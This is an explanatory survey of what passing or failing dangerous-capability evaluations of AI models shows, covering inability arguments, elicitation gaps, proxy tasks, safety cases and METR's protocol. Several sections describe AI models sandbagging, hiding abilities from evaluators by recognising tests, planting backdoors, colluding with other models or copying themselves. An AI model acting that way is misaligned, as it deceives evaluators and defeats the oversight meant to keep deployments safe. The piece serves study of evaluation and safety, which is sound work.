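# What success and failure on dangerous AI capability tests show

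## Dangerous capability tests and the two ways to read a result

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Developers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI run these tests on their new models, usually before release. Outside groups, including the nonprofit METR and the British government's AI Security Institute, run their own. The tests cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on important computer networks, and models that work against the people who run them.

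Dangerous capability tests exist because nobody can tell from a model's design what it can do. Its abilities come from training, not from engineers writing them in one at a time. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that developers find out what a system can do only by testing it, and that even testing sometimes fails to show them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments rely partly on these tests when they decide about releases. It also counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety policy for their most capable models in 2025.

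### From a feared harm to a decision

Most evaluations follow the same sequence, which starts with a threat model, an explicit account of who could cause a harm, by what steps, and where AI would help. For example, a criminal gang with modest skills might use a model to shut down a hospital's computers for ransom. The gang would have to get into the network, take over an account, gain administrator privileges, reach the machines that matter and lock them. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) describes this stage as drawing a graph in which each node is a capability and the arrows show which capabilities depend on others. The paper adds that evaluators usually don't write this graph down.

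Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real hospital, so they build a proxy task, which is a safe, measurable task that stands in for the dangerous step. For a hospital attack, the model might have to break into a practice network with known flaws. In biology the proxy is often less like the real thing, such as a set of questions about laboratory procedure. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends proxies on ethical grounds but warns that performance on them does not always predict what people would achieve in reality.

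The next step is elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, extra training and computing time that testers use to get a model's best performance. A model that fails when it has to answer in one go may well succeed once it can run commands, read the output and try again. Testers often use a helpful-only model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests, because refusals would hide any ability the model has. People disagree about how much elicitation is enough.

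The testers compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to tighten security, add filters, or delay or cancel the release. If the model stays below it, the release goes ahead. To anticipate what future models could do, developers test current ones for precursor capabilities, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones.

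Barnett and Thiergart reduce the chain for existing models to four steps: list the ways the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and act if it can. They criticize a further, unlisted step, in which evaluators assume that a model that cannot do the tasks probably lacks the dangerous capability and is therefore safe to deploy. Stated explicitly, that step is an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it cannot do the dangerous thing. A safety case is a structured argument, with its evidence and assumptions stated, that a system is safe in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expected most early safety cases to rest mainly on inability arguments, the simplest of which claims that the system crosses none of a list of capability thresholds.

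### Existence claims and universal claims

One valid success on a test proves that the model can do the task in at least one setup, meaning some combination of prompts, tools, training, computing time and number of attempts. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) calls such a demonstration conclusive and describes the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

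Testers have to check that a success was real and that the model did not find the answer in a stray file. The success rate also matters. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) uses a definition from philosophy, under which having a capability means that a system would reliably succeed if it "tried", so a single lucky run is not enough. But the rate that matters depends on the threat model, since an attacker who can see at once whether a break-in worked may be content with one success in a hundred attempts.

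Safety needs a universal claim: no setup available to an attacker, or to the model itself, makes the model succeed. Write $p(s)$ for the model's score in setup $s$, $T$ for the setups that the testers tried, $A$ for the setups available to an attacker or to the model, and $\theta$ for the score that counts as dangerous. The testers observe

$$\max_{s \in T} p(s) < \theta$$

and would like to conclude

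$$\max_{s \in A} p(s) < \theta.$$

The conclusion follows if the best setup in $T$ is at least as effective as the best one in $A$. If the task is pass-or-fail and every tested setup failed, this condition is also necessary, because the model would succeed in any better setup. With graded scores, the universal claim can hold even if $A$ contains a better setup. The difference between what testers got from a model and what someone could get from it is the elicitation gap, and the claim holds if this gap is smaller than the distance between the best observed score and $\theta$. If a score of 80% would be dangerous, a model that scores 10% leaves far more room for mediocre testing than one that scores 75%.

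No list of failures, however long, can establish the condition by itself, because the condition concerns setups that nobody ran. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes the further support needed as a substitution, in which testers replace the people or models they are worried about with a stand-in at least as dangerous. This is fairly easy to think about for human attackers, since testers can compare their own skill, labour and access with the attackers'. A large professional team should be able to outdo a lone amateur, but it may not be able to outdo a government's specialists. So the claim "no small criminal gang can get this model to take down a hospital" may be defensible when the same claim about everybody is not.

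Testing gets harder when the worry is what the model might do on its own. Testers then need to measure something close to the model's true limit, because in deployment it might use abilities that no human managed to draw out. It might also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on the test.

A failure is also harder to interpret than a success, even for the setup that was tested. Testers of ordinary security products face the same problem. *SoK* (2026) examines product testing under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where much of the work consists of trying a forbidden action and checking that the device refuses. Testers can see when two machines connect, but a correct refusal on an encrypted channel looks like a dropped connection with no visible cause, and a device that refuses for an unrelated reason has not passed.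 Similarly, a model may fail because it lacked the skill, a tool crashed, it refused, or time ran out, and the recorded score is the same in each case. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* distinguishes competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is successfully displaying it, and a failure is direct evidence only about performance.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to show how much more a success tells us than a failure. The two hypotheses are that the model can produce some harmful output under at least one procedure, and that it can do so under none. A reproduced success multiplies the odds on the first hypothesis by $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the probability of a false positive, so a 5% false-positive rate gives a factor of 20. A string of failures barely changes the odds, because a model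 that produces the output very rarely would probably fail all those trials too.

A model's failure on a test is evidence that it is not dangerous, to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have succeeded. People who conclude that failures prove nothing therefore go too far. In Kaur's illustrative case, a skilled testing campaign would succeed against nine in ten dangerous models and one in ten acceptable ones. If that campaign fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. To judge how much a failure shows, testers need to know how often their procedure succeeds on a model known to have the ability, but Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report this rate.

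### Necessary and sufficient proxies

The discussion so far has been about whether the model can do the test task. Whether it can do the harmful task is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the two tasks are connected.

Suppose someone wants to know whether a stranger could swim across a lake one kilometre wide, but the lake is closed. They could instead ask the stranger to swim either one length of a 25-metre pool or three kilometres in the open sea.

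| Test | Connection with crossing the lake | If the swimmer passes | If the swimmer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One length of a pool | Necessary: nobody can cross the lake without being able to do this | Little learned, since many people who manage one length could not cross | Strong evidence that the swimmer cannot cross |
| Three kilometres in the open sea | Sufficient: anybody who can do this can cross the lake | Strong evidence that the swimmer can cross | Little learned, since many people who fail could still cross |

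The pool length is a necessary proxy, meaning that a model must have the tested ability to cause the harm, so failing the test is evidence that the model can't cause it. The sea swim is a sufficient proxy, meaning that the tested ability is enough to cause the harm, so passing is evidence that the model can cause it.

Most dangerous capability tests support a conclusion from a pass or from a failure, but not from both. If a model answers textbook questions about viruses, that doesn't show it can help build a weapon. If a model fails to carry out an entire network attack unaided, it may still be useful to attackers, who could help it with the hard parts. For a pass to show danger and a failure to show safety, the test must measure an ability that is both necessary and sufficient for the harm. For most of the harms discussed here, a test that close to the real thing would be too dangerous or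 too unethical to run.

An argument from inability must therefore use necessary proxies. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes this requirement in its standard form of the argument, in which testers choose proxy tasks so that a system unable to do them is also unable to carry out the harmful strategies. Barnett and Thiergart require the same.

But necessary proxies tend to be easier than the harm itself, so improving models start to pass them before anyone knows whether the models can cause the harm. The test is then saturated, which means that models score too high for it to set an upper bound on their ability. The developer can no longer use the test to conclude that a model is below the capability threshold (a rule-out), but passing the test doesn't show that the model has reached the threshold (a rule-in).

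A lot of official language lives in the space between the two. In 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that came out of a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials in May 2026, reports that evaluations at multiple developers no longer rule out "high" risks of biological misuse. Both are statements about a lost rule-out. A reader who takes them as findings that the models do provide such help has read a pool length as a sea swim. (Treating such a model as dangerous may still be the right policy. That is a decision about caution, and it does not need a rule-in.)

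It is also hard to show that a tested capability is necessary for causing harm. That depends partly on the threat model. If the gang already has a member who can break into networks, the model's failure at that step doesn't protect anyone. There may also be another way to cause the same harm without the tested capability, just as the swimmer who can't manage a pool length can still cross the water in a rowing boat.

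In its published inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need, among other things, the stealth of a top human to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objected that severe harm doesn't require stealth, citing accidents such as the one at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty code sent out runaway orders for 45 minutes and the firm lost more than $460 million.

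Inferring safety from a model's failure on a test thus assumes both that the model really cannot do the task and that the harm requires the task. Either assumption can be false. Inferring danger from a success assumes that the result carries over to real settings, which people tend to forget because the success itself is so clear. A model that breaks into a practice network with planted flaws has proved only that it can break into networks of that kind. Whether it could break into a hospital's network depends on how much harder or easier that network is. Barnett and Thiergart note that real settings sometimes allow better performance than the test did, because the test was too narrow or ruled out approaches that its designers never considered.

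### A bound on capability and a bound on risk

Risk, meaning how much harm a model will lead to, depends not only on what the model can do but also on who wants to cause harm, the safeguards around the model, and obstacles that good advice can't remove. Someone with flawless instructions for making a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and the practical skill to do the work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back.

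A developer can therefore concede the capability and still argue that the risk is low. Suppose the model does break into the practice network. For the same test score, the risk depends on how the company releases the model. If the company offers it only to vetted security firms and watches for abuse, the gang may never get any useful help from it. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), anybody can download it, remove the refusals and use it unmonitored.

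A single score is therefore a poor measure of danger. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, notes that measuring only hazardous knowledge overstates risk, because a model may know the facts but refuse to share them. It also notes that measuring only the refusal rate understates risk, because a model that refuses nearly everything may give real help on the few requests it answers. Risk can also change after testing. In an example from *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), evaluators assess a system under restricted access, and somebody later connects it to more powerful tools or offers it to different users, so that, in the notation above, $A$ grows while $T$ stays the same.

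Showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability supports a firmer conclusion about risk than showing that it has one. A model that cannot do the dangerous thing in any setup cannot do it for anyone, even without safeguards. *Safety Cases* makes the strongest form of this argument, that the systems would be too weak to be dangerous even if the developer released them openly and removed every restriction. But the argument covers only the harms in the threat model. A system that is very bad at plotting can still do serious damage if people put it in charge of something important, and the external reviewers of DeepMind's case list unreliability among the ways an AI system could cause severe harm.

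Some companies assess marginal risk, the amount a new model adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. This baseline moves as those technologies change, so a model can succeed on a dangerous capability test and still count as acceptable if a rival's product already offers the same help. To determine whether it does, evaluators need to find out what malicious users could do without the new model, which the test score doesn't measure.

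## The view that tests show only what a model can do

Many researchers hold that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this a commonplace of AI evaluation and cites Barnett and Thiergart. Their paper on what evaluations can and cannot do came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligent AI.

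Barnett and Thiergart argue that a failure, on its own, isn't strong evidence that a model lacks the ability, and that more thorough testing won't change this. This goes further than the logical point that no list of failures proves a universal claim. They limit their argument to the current paradigm, in which people measure what a model can do by watching what it does. It wouldn't apply to a method that read a model's abilities directly from its weights.

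### Why a failure sets no ceiling

Testers can't tell when they have found the best a model can do. If the score stops rising after a team has tried forty prompts and three sets of tools, either the model has reached its limit or the team has run out of ideas. Barnett and Thiergart say there is no principled way to tell whether elicitation is complete. They cite GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that exploited 5% of the software flaws in one test, and all of them once other researchers gave it better tools and several attempts.

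Even if a team used the best method available on the day of the test, its result would go out of date. The weights may stay the same for years while people invent new tools, prompting methods and kinds of extra training, any of which could let the model do what it failed to do before.

A model can also pick up a skill from material in its prompt without retraining, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a model can break into the practice network and take over an account, but can't gain administrator privileges. In real use it might read the software's manual, or the error messages from its own failed attempts, and work out the missing step. Barnett and Thiergart say that testers have trouble predicting when this will happen, and that a model that narrowly fails every component task could still reach the required level this way. This is a problem for necessary proxies in particular,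 because failing a necessary test is reassuring only if the model will still lack the skill when it needs it.

All of this applies only to abilities that somebody thought to test. Barnett and Thiergart add that threat models are incomplete, and that the gaps may be hard to guess because AI systems learn so differently from people. A language model that had also trained on genomes might spot a biological threat that no human has noticed, so nobody would have written a test for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), the earlier edition of the scientists' research agenda, also says that people often discover unexpected capabilities only after a system is in use.

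Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests for precursor capabilities don't solve the problem either. A developer that finds no precursors assumes it can safely train a somewhat larger model before testing again. But the precursor and the dangerous ability may both appear before the next test, either because one soon follows the other or because a single improvement, such as a better training method, produces both at once.

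These reasons differ in strength. The points about later inventions and unlisted threats apply to any test, and people still draw conclusions from tests of bridges and drugs. If Barnett and Thiergart are right, AI models are different because their test results can change so much without any change to the model. How much the results usually change is an empirical question that one striking example can't settle.

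### Outdoing an attacker and outdoing the model

Barnett and Thiergart say that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds, but they accept that evaluations could in principle assess the risk of human misuse. The two positions are consistent because a bound on misuse has to cover only the setups attackers can put together. Testers can claim such a bound if they are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses for the model.

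Testers can have advantages over attackers. They may get a helpful-only model, or permission to train the model on the dangerous task, while attackers get a version that refuses and that they can't modify. But these advantages last only while the weights stay secret. If the developer publishes the weights, or somebody steals them, attackers start from about the same position as the testers. Any conclusion that relies on such an advantage therefore depends partly on the company's computer security. Barnett and Thiergart cite experts who believed in 2024 that a determined government could steal the weights of the leading models.

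Misuse by governments is especially hard to bound, because what governments can do is classified, so testers can't easily check whether they would get more out of a model than a government would. Barnett and Thiergart find this less worrying in one respect, since a capable government might find it easier to attack directly than to spend months getting help from a mediocre model. This stops being true once a model offers something new, and a model with less than human skill could do that by automating attacks on a scale no human team could manage. In 2024 they concluded that the conditions for bounding misuse were achievable in principle but that no existing evaluation met them.

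When a model acts on its own, testers have to be better than the model at using its abilities, even if it is sandbagging. Some researchers have proposed fine-tuning the model (training it further) on examples of the task done well, so that it can't keep pretending to be bad at it. Barnett and Thiergart think this might work for known kinds of software flaw, where people can supply the examples. It can't work for a kind of flaw that no human has discovered, since nobody has examples to train on. According to Redwood Research, AI agents also often do best with methods that people wouldn't use, so training them to imitate people could make them worse. In one set of research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

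In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Evan Hubinger argues that a model has an advantage in telling tests from real use, because some things are much easier to recognise than to fake. His example, which he credits to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of a particular enormous number. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't produce them, so no test would trigger the bad behaviour. However, the model would also pass up nearly every real opportunity to misbehave.

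Mahran turns the worry about concealment into a theorem. The theory describes each agent by the inputs that it can tell apart. Write $s \equiv_A s'$ when the evaluator $A$ cannot distinguish inputs $s$ and $s'$, and $s \equiv_B s'$ when the model $B$ cannot. The model is at least as sharp as the evaluator if, for every pair of inputs,

$$s \equiv_B s' \;\Rightarrow\; s \equiv_A s'.$$

If an agent's reply depends only on what it perceives, a model that can't distinguish two inputs must answer both the same way. When the inputs call for different answers, an evaluator who can distinguish them and tries both will see the model fail. But a model that can make every distinction its evaluator can is able to group inputs as the evaluator does and hide any finer distinctions it perceives. Similarly, a novice wine taster can't fake the ability to tell one Burgundy from another, though an expert can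 pretend to know only red from white.

It follows that a pass proves a model has at least a certain sharpness but sets no upper limit on it, and that nobody can detect a perfect imitation of a weaker model from behaviour alone. Pressing the model harder doesn't help if it keeps up the imitation. Mahran concludes that a safety case based only on behaviour must assume the model's cooperation. But the theorem covers only the ability to tell inputs apart, which a task may require but which isn't enough to do the task. It also assumes that the model can work out how to imitate a weaker one. The theorem shows that an ideal model could conceal its abilities, but not whether any real model could keep doing so.

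### What to do with a lower bound

Barnett and Thiergart would keep testing models. A demonstrated ability shows the minimum that a developer's safeguards must withstand, and they describe a bad result as the latest point at which somebody must act. But they oppose waiting for that result. For misaligned models in particular, a test after training may come too late, because the developer could lose control of the model while training it or using it internally. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) similarly criticizes the habit of testing just before release. Unlike a car, which endangers people mainly once customers drive it, a powerful model can do harm while it is still inside the company, for example if somebody steals it.

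Barnett and Thiergart recommend conservative red lines, under which a developer commits to halting development when a model reaches a set score and resuming only when it has a principled argument for safety. They want outsiders to be able to verify the commitment, and independent auditors to have the same access to the model as the developer's own staff. In a companion paper, they also recommend that regulators halt development if the developer can't justify the assumptions behind its tests, even if the model has failed every test. This rule puts the burden of proof on the developer. It would halt a great deal of development, since Barnett and Thiergart think many of those assumptions can't currently be justified.

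The paper doesn't resolve how low a red line should be set. Suppose that a score of 80% on some test would be dangerous, and a developer agrees to stop at 40%. A model that scores 39% passes, but this protects people only if nobody can raise its score by another 41 points. Knowing that would require an upper bound on the elicitation gap, and Barnett and Thiergart say that nobody knows how to establish one. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement would have exceeded the margin in this example. Anyone who sets a red line is therefore guessing at an upper bound. Their advice amounts to setting the line low, which is sensible, but they concede that they can't define "conservative enough" and have no adequate answer to what would make AI systems safe.

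The two have not publicly withdrawn the argument. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's list of posts through September 2026 includes no correction to the paper, and the team has moved on to other work. In November 2025 it published a draft international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some research. A limit on training appeals to people with this view because it doesn't depend on how well anybody tests the model.

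### The o1 system card

In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, along with a system card, the document in which a developer reports its safety tests. The rules stated in the card allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if its risk after safeguards scored "medium" or below (OpenAI, 2024). This sets an upper limit on risk, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) pointed out in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI also told readers of the card to treat the test results as a lower bound on capability, since better prompting, more training or longer runs might reveal more.

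Mowshowitz's main complaint was that OpenAI had run many of the tests on an earlier version of the model that followed instructions less well than the released one. This matters little if the results are read as a lower bound, because the released version can presumably do whatever the weaker one could, but it makes them almost useless as an upper bound. METR, which had tested o1 as an autonomous agent, also declined to offer its result as a good upper bound. Performance had risen a lot as its staff adapted their tools to the model, and about 70% of the remaining failures looked spurious, such as mistakes in using the tools. According to the system card quoted in the forum post *OpenAI o1*, METR also could not confidently put an upper bound on what the preview models could do that September.

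The best-known phrasing of the objection comes from Lawrence Chan (LawrenceC), then at METR, who wrote in a reply to Mowshowitz that elicitation gives existence proofs and rarely if ever completeness proofs. Chan argued that there are far too many reasonable prompts to try them all, so arguments that a model can't do something tend to rest on an unstated assumption that the testers tried as hard as anyone could after release. Chan thought this assumption was almost certainly false because the testing effort is so small compared with the number of people who will use the model.

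Chan argued that testers can get a reasonable upper bound if they have a substantial advantage over users, such as a model without refusal training or the chance to fine-tune it. OpenAI gave biology experts such a model in its early tests. But Chan complained that testers rarely have these advantages, for practical and economic reasons. Barnett and Thiergart say something similar about misuse, but Chan's account makes the missing upper bound look more like a lack of effort than a limit of the method.

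### Whether demonstrations are enough

If tests can only show what a model can do, perhaps policy should make do with that. A commenter argued this in January 2024 under *We need a science of evals* (2024), a post from the evaluation group Apollo Research. One dangerous success is much easier to show than the absence of any, and a video of a model copying itself across the internet would probably move governments more than any statistical bound. Testers should therefore get good at finding frightening demonstrations quickly. The commenter added that nobody has proved aeroplanes safe in all conditions. Engineers know the conditions in which a plane has to work, and airlines keep it within them. (The commenter also admitted that the conditions in which people use language models vary in far more ways.)

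Apollo replied that people will read an absence of demonstrations as good news whatever the testers say. "We ran all the tests and found nothing" is persuasive when permission to deploy depends on not failing them. Apollo also rejected the comparison with aeroplanes, because an engineer who says that a wing will break at most once in ten million miles, within a given temperature range, has stated an upper bound.

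The commenter answered that a skilled team has a good chance of demonstrating the danger if a model is dangerous, and that the important thing is for the danger to lead to a response. But then a skilled team's failure to demonstrate danger would be evidence of safety, which largely contradicts the view that tests show only what a model can do. Relying on demonstrations works only to the extent that failures are informative, so it also requires a rough upper bound on what the model can do.

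Someone also has to act on the demonstration. Barnett and Thiergart expected that a bad result would be followed by strong economic and political pressure to accept a quick fix or to dismiss the result because the science is young. In August 2026, the MIRI Technical Governance Team was still asking whether such warnings would motivate an effective response.

Testers may be able to estimate a rough upper bound on a model's abilities even if they can't guarantee one. In the forum discussion *Why are you sure that effective "evals" can exist even in principle?*, a defender of evaluations proposed forecasting instead of trying to prove that no future technique will ever unlock an ability. Testers would record what they achieved with, say, a million dollars of effort, estimate what ten or a thousand times as much would achieve, and treat the model as dangerous if the top of a 95% range crossed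 the threshold. Another participant replied that this depends on how gains change with effort, which nobody had yet established. The forecasts will be useful if extra effort brings steadily shrinking gains. But if new techniques sometimes make a model ten times better without warning, and help some models but not others, the range will be too wide to support releasing any model.

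## The view that failure can limit risk under stated assumptions

Almost everyone accepts that some AI models are too weak to do certain kinds of harm. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, fails at tasks far easier than shutting down a hospital's computers, so people are confident that it can't do that. *Safety Cases*, whose lead author is the safety researcher Joshua Clymer, uses GPT-2 as its example of a model that is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Clymer and others think the same reasoning can work for stronger models if developers state the assumptions behind their conclusion and defend each one.

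### The premises of an inability argument

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The threat model covers the important routes to harm.
2. Causing the harm requires the ability that the proxy task measures.
3. The testers' elicitation was at least as good as the best available to the people, or the model, that they are worried about.
4. The testers ran enough trials to notice the ability if the model had it.
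5. The deployment stays as it was during testing, or the testers test again when it changes.

If all five assumptions hold and the model fails the test, it is unlikely to cause the harm in that deployment. A change in deployment can include a change in the model itself. In an example from *Safety Cases*, a model that can't develop biological weapons keeps training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors and works out steps it couldn't before.

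*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could defend such an argument about cyberattacks. One claim in the template is that the model can't make a technical non-expert as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice" at finding and exploiting flaws in critical national infrastructure. To support this claim, testers would first measure how well non-experts and apprentices solve a set of hacking puzzles with only internet search. These scores show how well the model would have to do to be of real use to a non-expert. For each inference, the developer lists the assumptions it depends on and any "defeaters", which are reasons it might fail. One defeater is that evaluators under commercial pressure might choose puzzles the model is bad at.

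Nobody can list every route to harm, so Goemans and colleagues would start with the easiest. If a model can't help with the attacks that need the least skill, it probably can't help with harder ones. This inference is weaker for a model with uneven abilities, which might fail at a simple task but succeed at one that people find hard. For new kinds of attack that nobody has foreseen, they rely on monitoring after release, with a written plan for revising the safety case and taking the model offline in an emergency. This replaces part of the premise about threat models with a promise to act. They admit that harm could occur before the developer responds, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

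The template treats each claim as true or false, and Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work should attach probabilities. If each of the five premises had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the others, all five would hold only 59% of the time. To be 95% sure of all five, a developer would need to be about 99% sure of each. If any premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to think the model is safe, though the model could still be safe.

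Barnett and Thiergart doubt that tests can set upper bounds at all. In *Declare and Justify*, they propose that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind each evaluation, with a justification for each, and that outside experts review them. Developers could withhold anything that would alert attackers to a new threat. A developer that couldn't justify its assumptions could draw conclusions only about the specific tests it ran.

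They list three assumptions for existing models, which match the premises about threat models, proxies and elicitation. They think developers might be able to justify all three for misuse by people, but see no clear way to do so for a model acting on its own, which might succeed by methods humans wouldn't use and that don't require the proxy ability. They also list seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. Forecasters could earn trust by building a track record, but there may not be many generations of models left before one is dangerous.

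So the two camps disagree mainly about models that act on their own, and less about misuse than their slogans suggest.

### How far a failure should move an estimate

Failing a test is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even when the test is mediocre, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its model has a 20% chance of having some dangerous ability. The test detects the ability in 60% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 2% of models that lack it.

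In a hypothetical group of 1,000 such models, 200 have the ability. The test catches 120 of these and misses 80. Of the 800 models without the ability, 16 appear to succeed and 784 fail. Of the 136 successes, 120 are by capable models, so a success raises the probability that a model has the ability from 20% to about 88%. Of the 864 failures, 80 are by capable models, so a failure lowers that probability from 20% to about 9%.

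In general, if $p$ is the probability before the test, $d$ the share of capable models that it catches and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$P(\text{capable} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

| | Test catches 60% of capable models | Test catches 95% of capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 20% | 20% |
| After a success | 88% | 92% |
| After a failure | 9% | 1% |

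A failure would show nothing only if $d$ equalled $f$, which here would mean that the test caught just 2% of capable models. Few people believe their tests are that bad. Raising the share of capable models that the test catches from 60% to 95% hardly changes what a success shows, but it makes a failure about seven times as reassuring. A fairly weak test can therefore be enough for a developer that only wants to find dangerous abilities, but ruling them out requires a very good test.

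A failure is less reassuring when the developer has more reason to expect the ability. If the next model is so much stronger that the developer starts at 70%, a failure on the better test still leaves an 11% chance that it has the ability. Sandbagging also makes a failure less reassuring. If there is a 10% chance that a capable model would hide the ability perfectly, the better test catches 85.5% of capable models instead of 95%. With the original starting probability, the chance that the model has the ability after a failure is then 3.6%, almost three times the figure without sandbagging.

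Barnett and Thiergart could accept this arithmetic and reply that nobody knows $d$. Its value depends largely on elicitation and the number of trials, so a developer can claim a high value only by defending the premises about both. The calculation also leaves out the remaining premises, which connect the tested ability to real harm.

### Safety margins

A developer that is unsure of its elicitation can still draw a conclusion from a model's failure if the model is far from dangerous. *Safety Cases* calls this distance a margin of safety and recommends measuring it with easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, if the danger is a real cyberattack carried out without human help and a model can do only the second-easiest version, the margin is the difference in difficulty between that version and the real attack.

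How large the margin has to be depends on how long it has to last. Let $b$ be the best score that testers got, $g_0$ the extra that somebody else could get today, and $g(t)$ the further gain from new tools and methods over the next $t$ months. If $\theta$ is the dangerous score, the developer needs

$$b + g_0 + g(t) < \theta.$$

Suppose the testers scored 40%, the best outsider could add 10 points, better methods add 5 points a month, and 80% would be dangerous. The bound then holds for just under six months. A developer that retests every three months has to predict only three months of progress, which is much easier than predicting all future progress. This partly answers the objection that nobody can say how conservative the assumptions need to be. Regular retesting doesn't help against a sudden jump like GPT-4 Turbo's.

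*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments on three scales. Their practicality is moderate to strong, because developers can run the tests now, although working out when fine-tuning reliably draws out an ability could take significant research. Their maximum strength is strong, meaning that with a large margin they could reduce the risk of catastrophe to an acceptable level on their own. Their scalability is weak, because a system able to automate half of the cognitive work in a major economy, by economic value, would probably have some of the dangerous abilities, such as earning enough online to pay for copies of itself. An inability argument that is very strong for a weak model can therefore be useless for the stronger models that commercial developers are trying to build.

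### Standing in for attackers and for the model

In Redwood Research's post on elicitation, Clymer defines a bounding adversary as a stand-in that is at least as dangerous as the person or model it replaces. The usual stand-in for human attackers is a red team, a group the developer pays to attack its own system. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The team probably outnumbers the lone terrorists who might try to use the model, and its members are probably more skilled. If somebody publishes a better way to build tools around the model, both the terrorists and the red team can use it. If the red team still can't get the model to do the dangerous task, the terrorists probably can't either. This method is called human-bounding elicitation, and it estimates an upper limit on what people could achieve by prompting, modifying or building on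 a model.

Generalization-bounding elicitation addresses a different worry, that something the model encounters in real use will trigger dangerous behaviour that testing never showed. Here the developer needs a stand-in for the model itself. Suppose a company fears that its coding model will plant backdoors (hidden ways to gain access) in the company's software. A red team can prompt the model to try its hardest to do this on practice projects, with the company's monitoring switched on. The company then uses the results to make a conservative estimate of how many backdoors an uncooperative model could plant during a real deployment.

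The estimate is too low if the model sandbagged, meaning it deliberately did worse than it could. Clymer argues that if a model sandbags on only a few tasks, those scores will look odd beside the others, and if it sandbags on many, ordinary training will probably remove the habit because engineers are constantly trying to improve the model. But a model might still hide an important ability. Suppose the developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model to do its best on five and tests it on the other five. A model that sandbags only on the task about colluding with other models could keep doing so if that task is among the five used for testing. The low score may not seem odd, because people may not know what good performance on that task looks like. Clymer treats how well this kind of elicitation works as a messy empirical question.

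### Fixed deployments and open weights

Clymer's comparison of a red team with attackers applies to what he calls a stationary deployment, in which the model and its surroundings don't change. Real deployments change, but a developer can treat one as a series of short stationary periods. The developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable to an attacker as the current ones, and tests it again as tools and training methods improve. If a new test goes badly, the developer restricts or withdraws the model.

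A developer can withdraw a model only while the weights stay on its servers. Once the developer publishes them, people can apply any later invention to the copies for as long as they exist. Clymer doubts that a developer could find a bounding adversary for the entire machine-learning research community. The red team can keep testing an open model and may find that it has become dangerous, but nobody can recall it. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. Goemans and colleagues conclude that a safety case for an open model needs more foresight, because the developer can't rely on correcting mistakes later.

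A very weak model is an exception. GPT-2's weights have been public for years without causing much alarm. For a model closer to the threshold, the developer would have to forecast everything people might do with it over its lifetime.

### METR's protocol for autonomous models

In 2024 METR published an example protocol that a developer could use to put these ideas into practice. It covers models that could cause catastrophic harm without humans doing the difficult parts, including models that are stolen and put to use. METR wanted a small team to be able to run the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars.

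METR sorts its tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 tasks take one to four minutes, and the range gets four times longer with each level, up to 64 to 256 hours. One of the longest tasks is to find a flaw in a network, write a worm that exploits it, and turn the network into a botnet, a group of hijacked computers under one controller. Testers work out the model's average success rate at each level and add the seven averages to get $L$. The score is a time horizon in hours:

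$$H = \frac{4^{L}}{60}.$$

One of METR's made-up models has success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the five easiest levels and zero on the others. Its $L$ is 3.34, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours.

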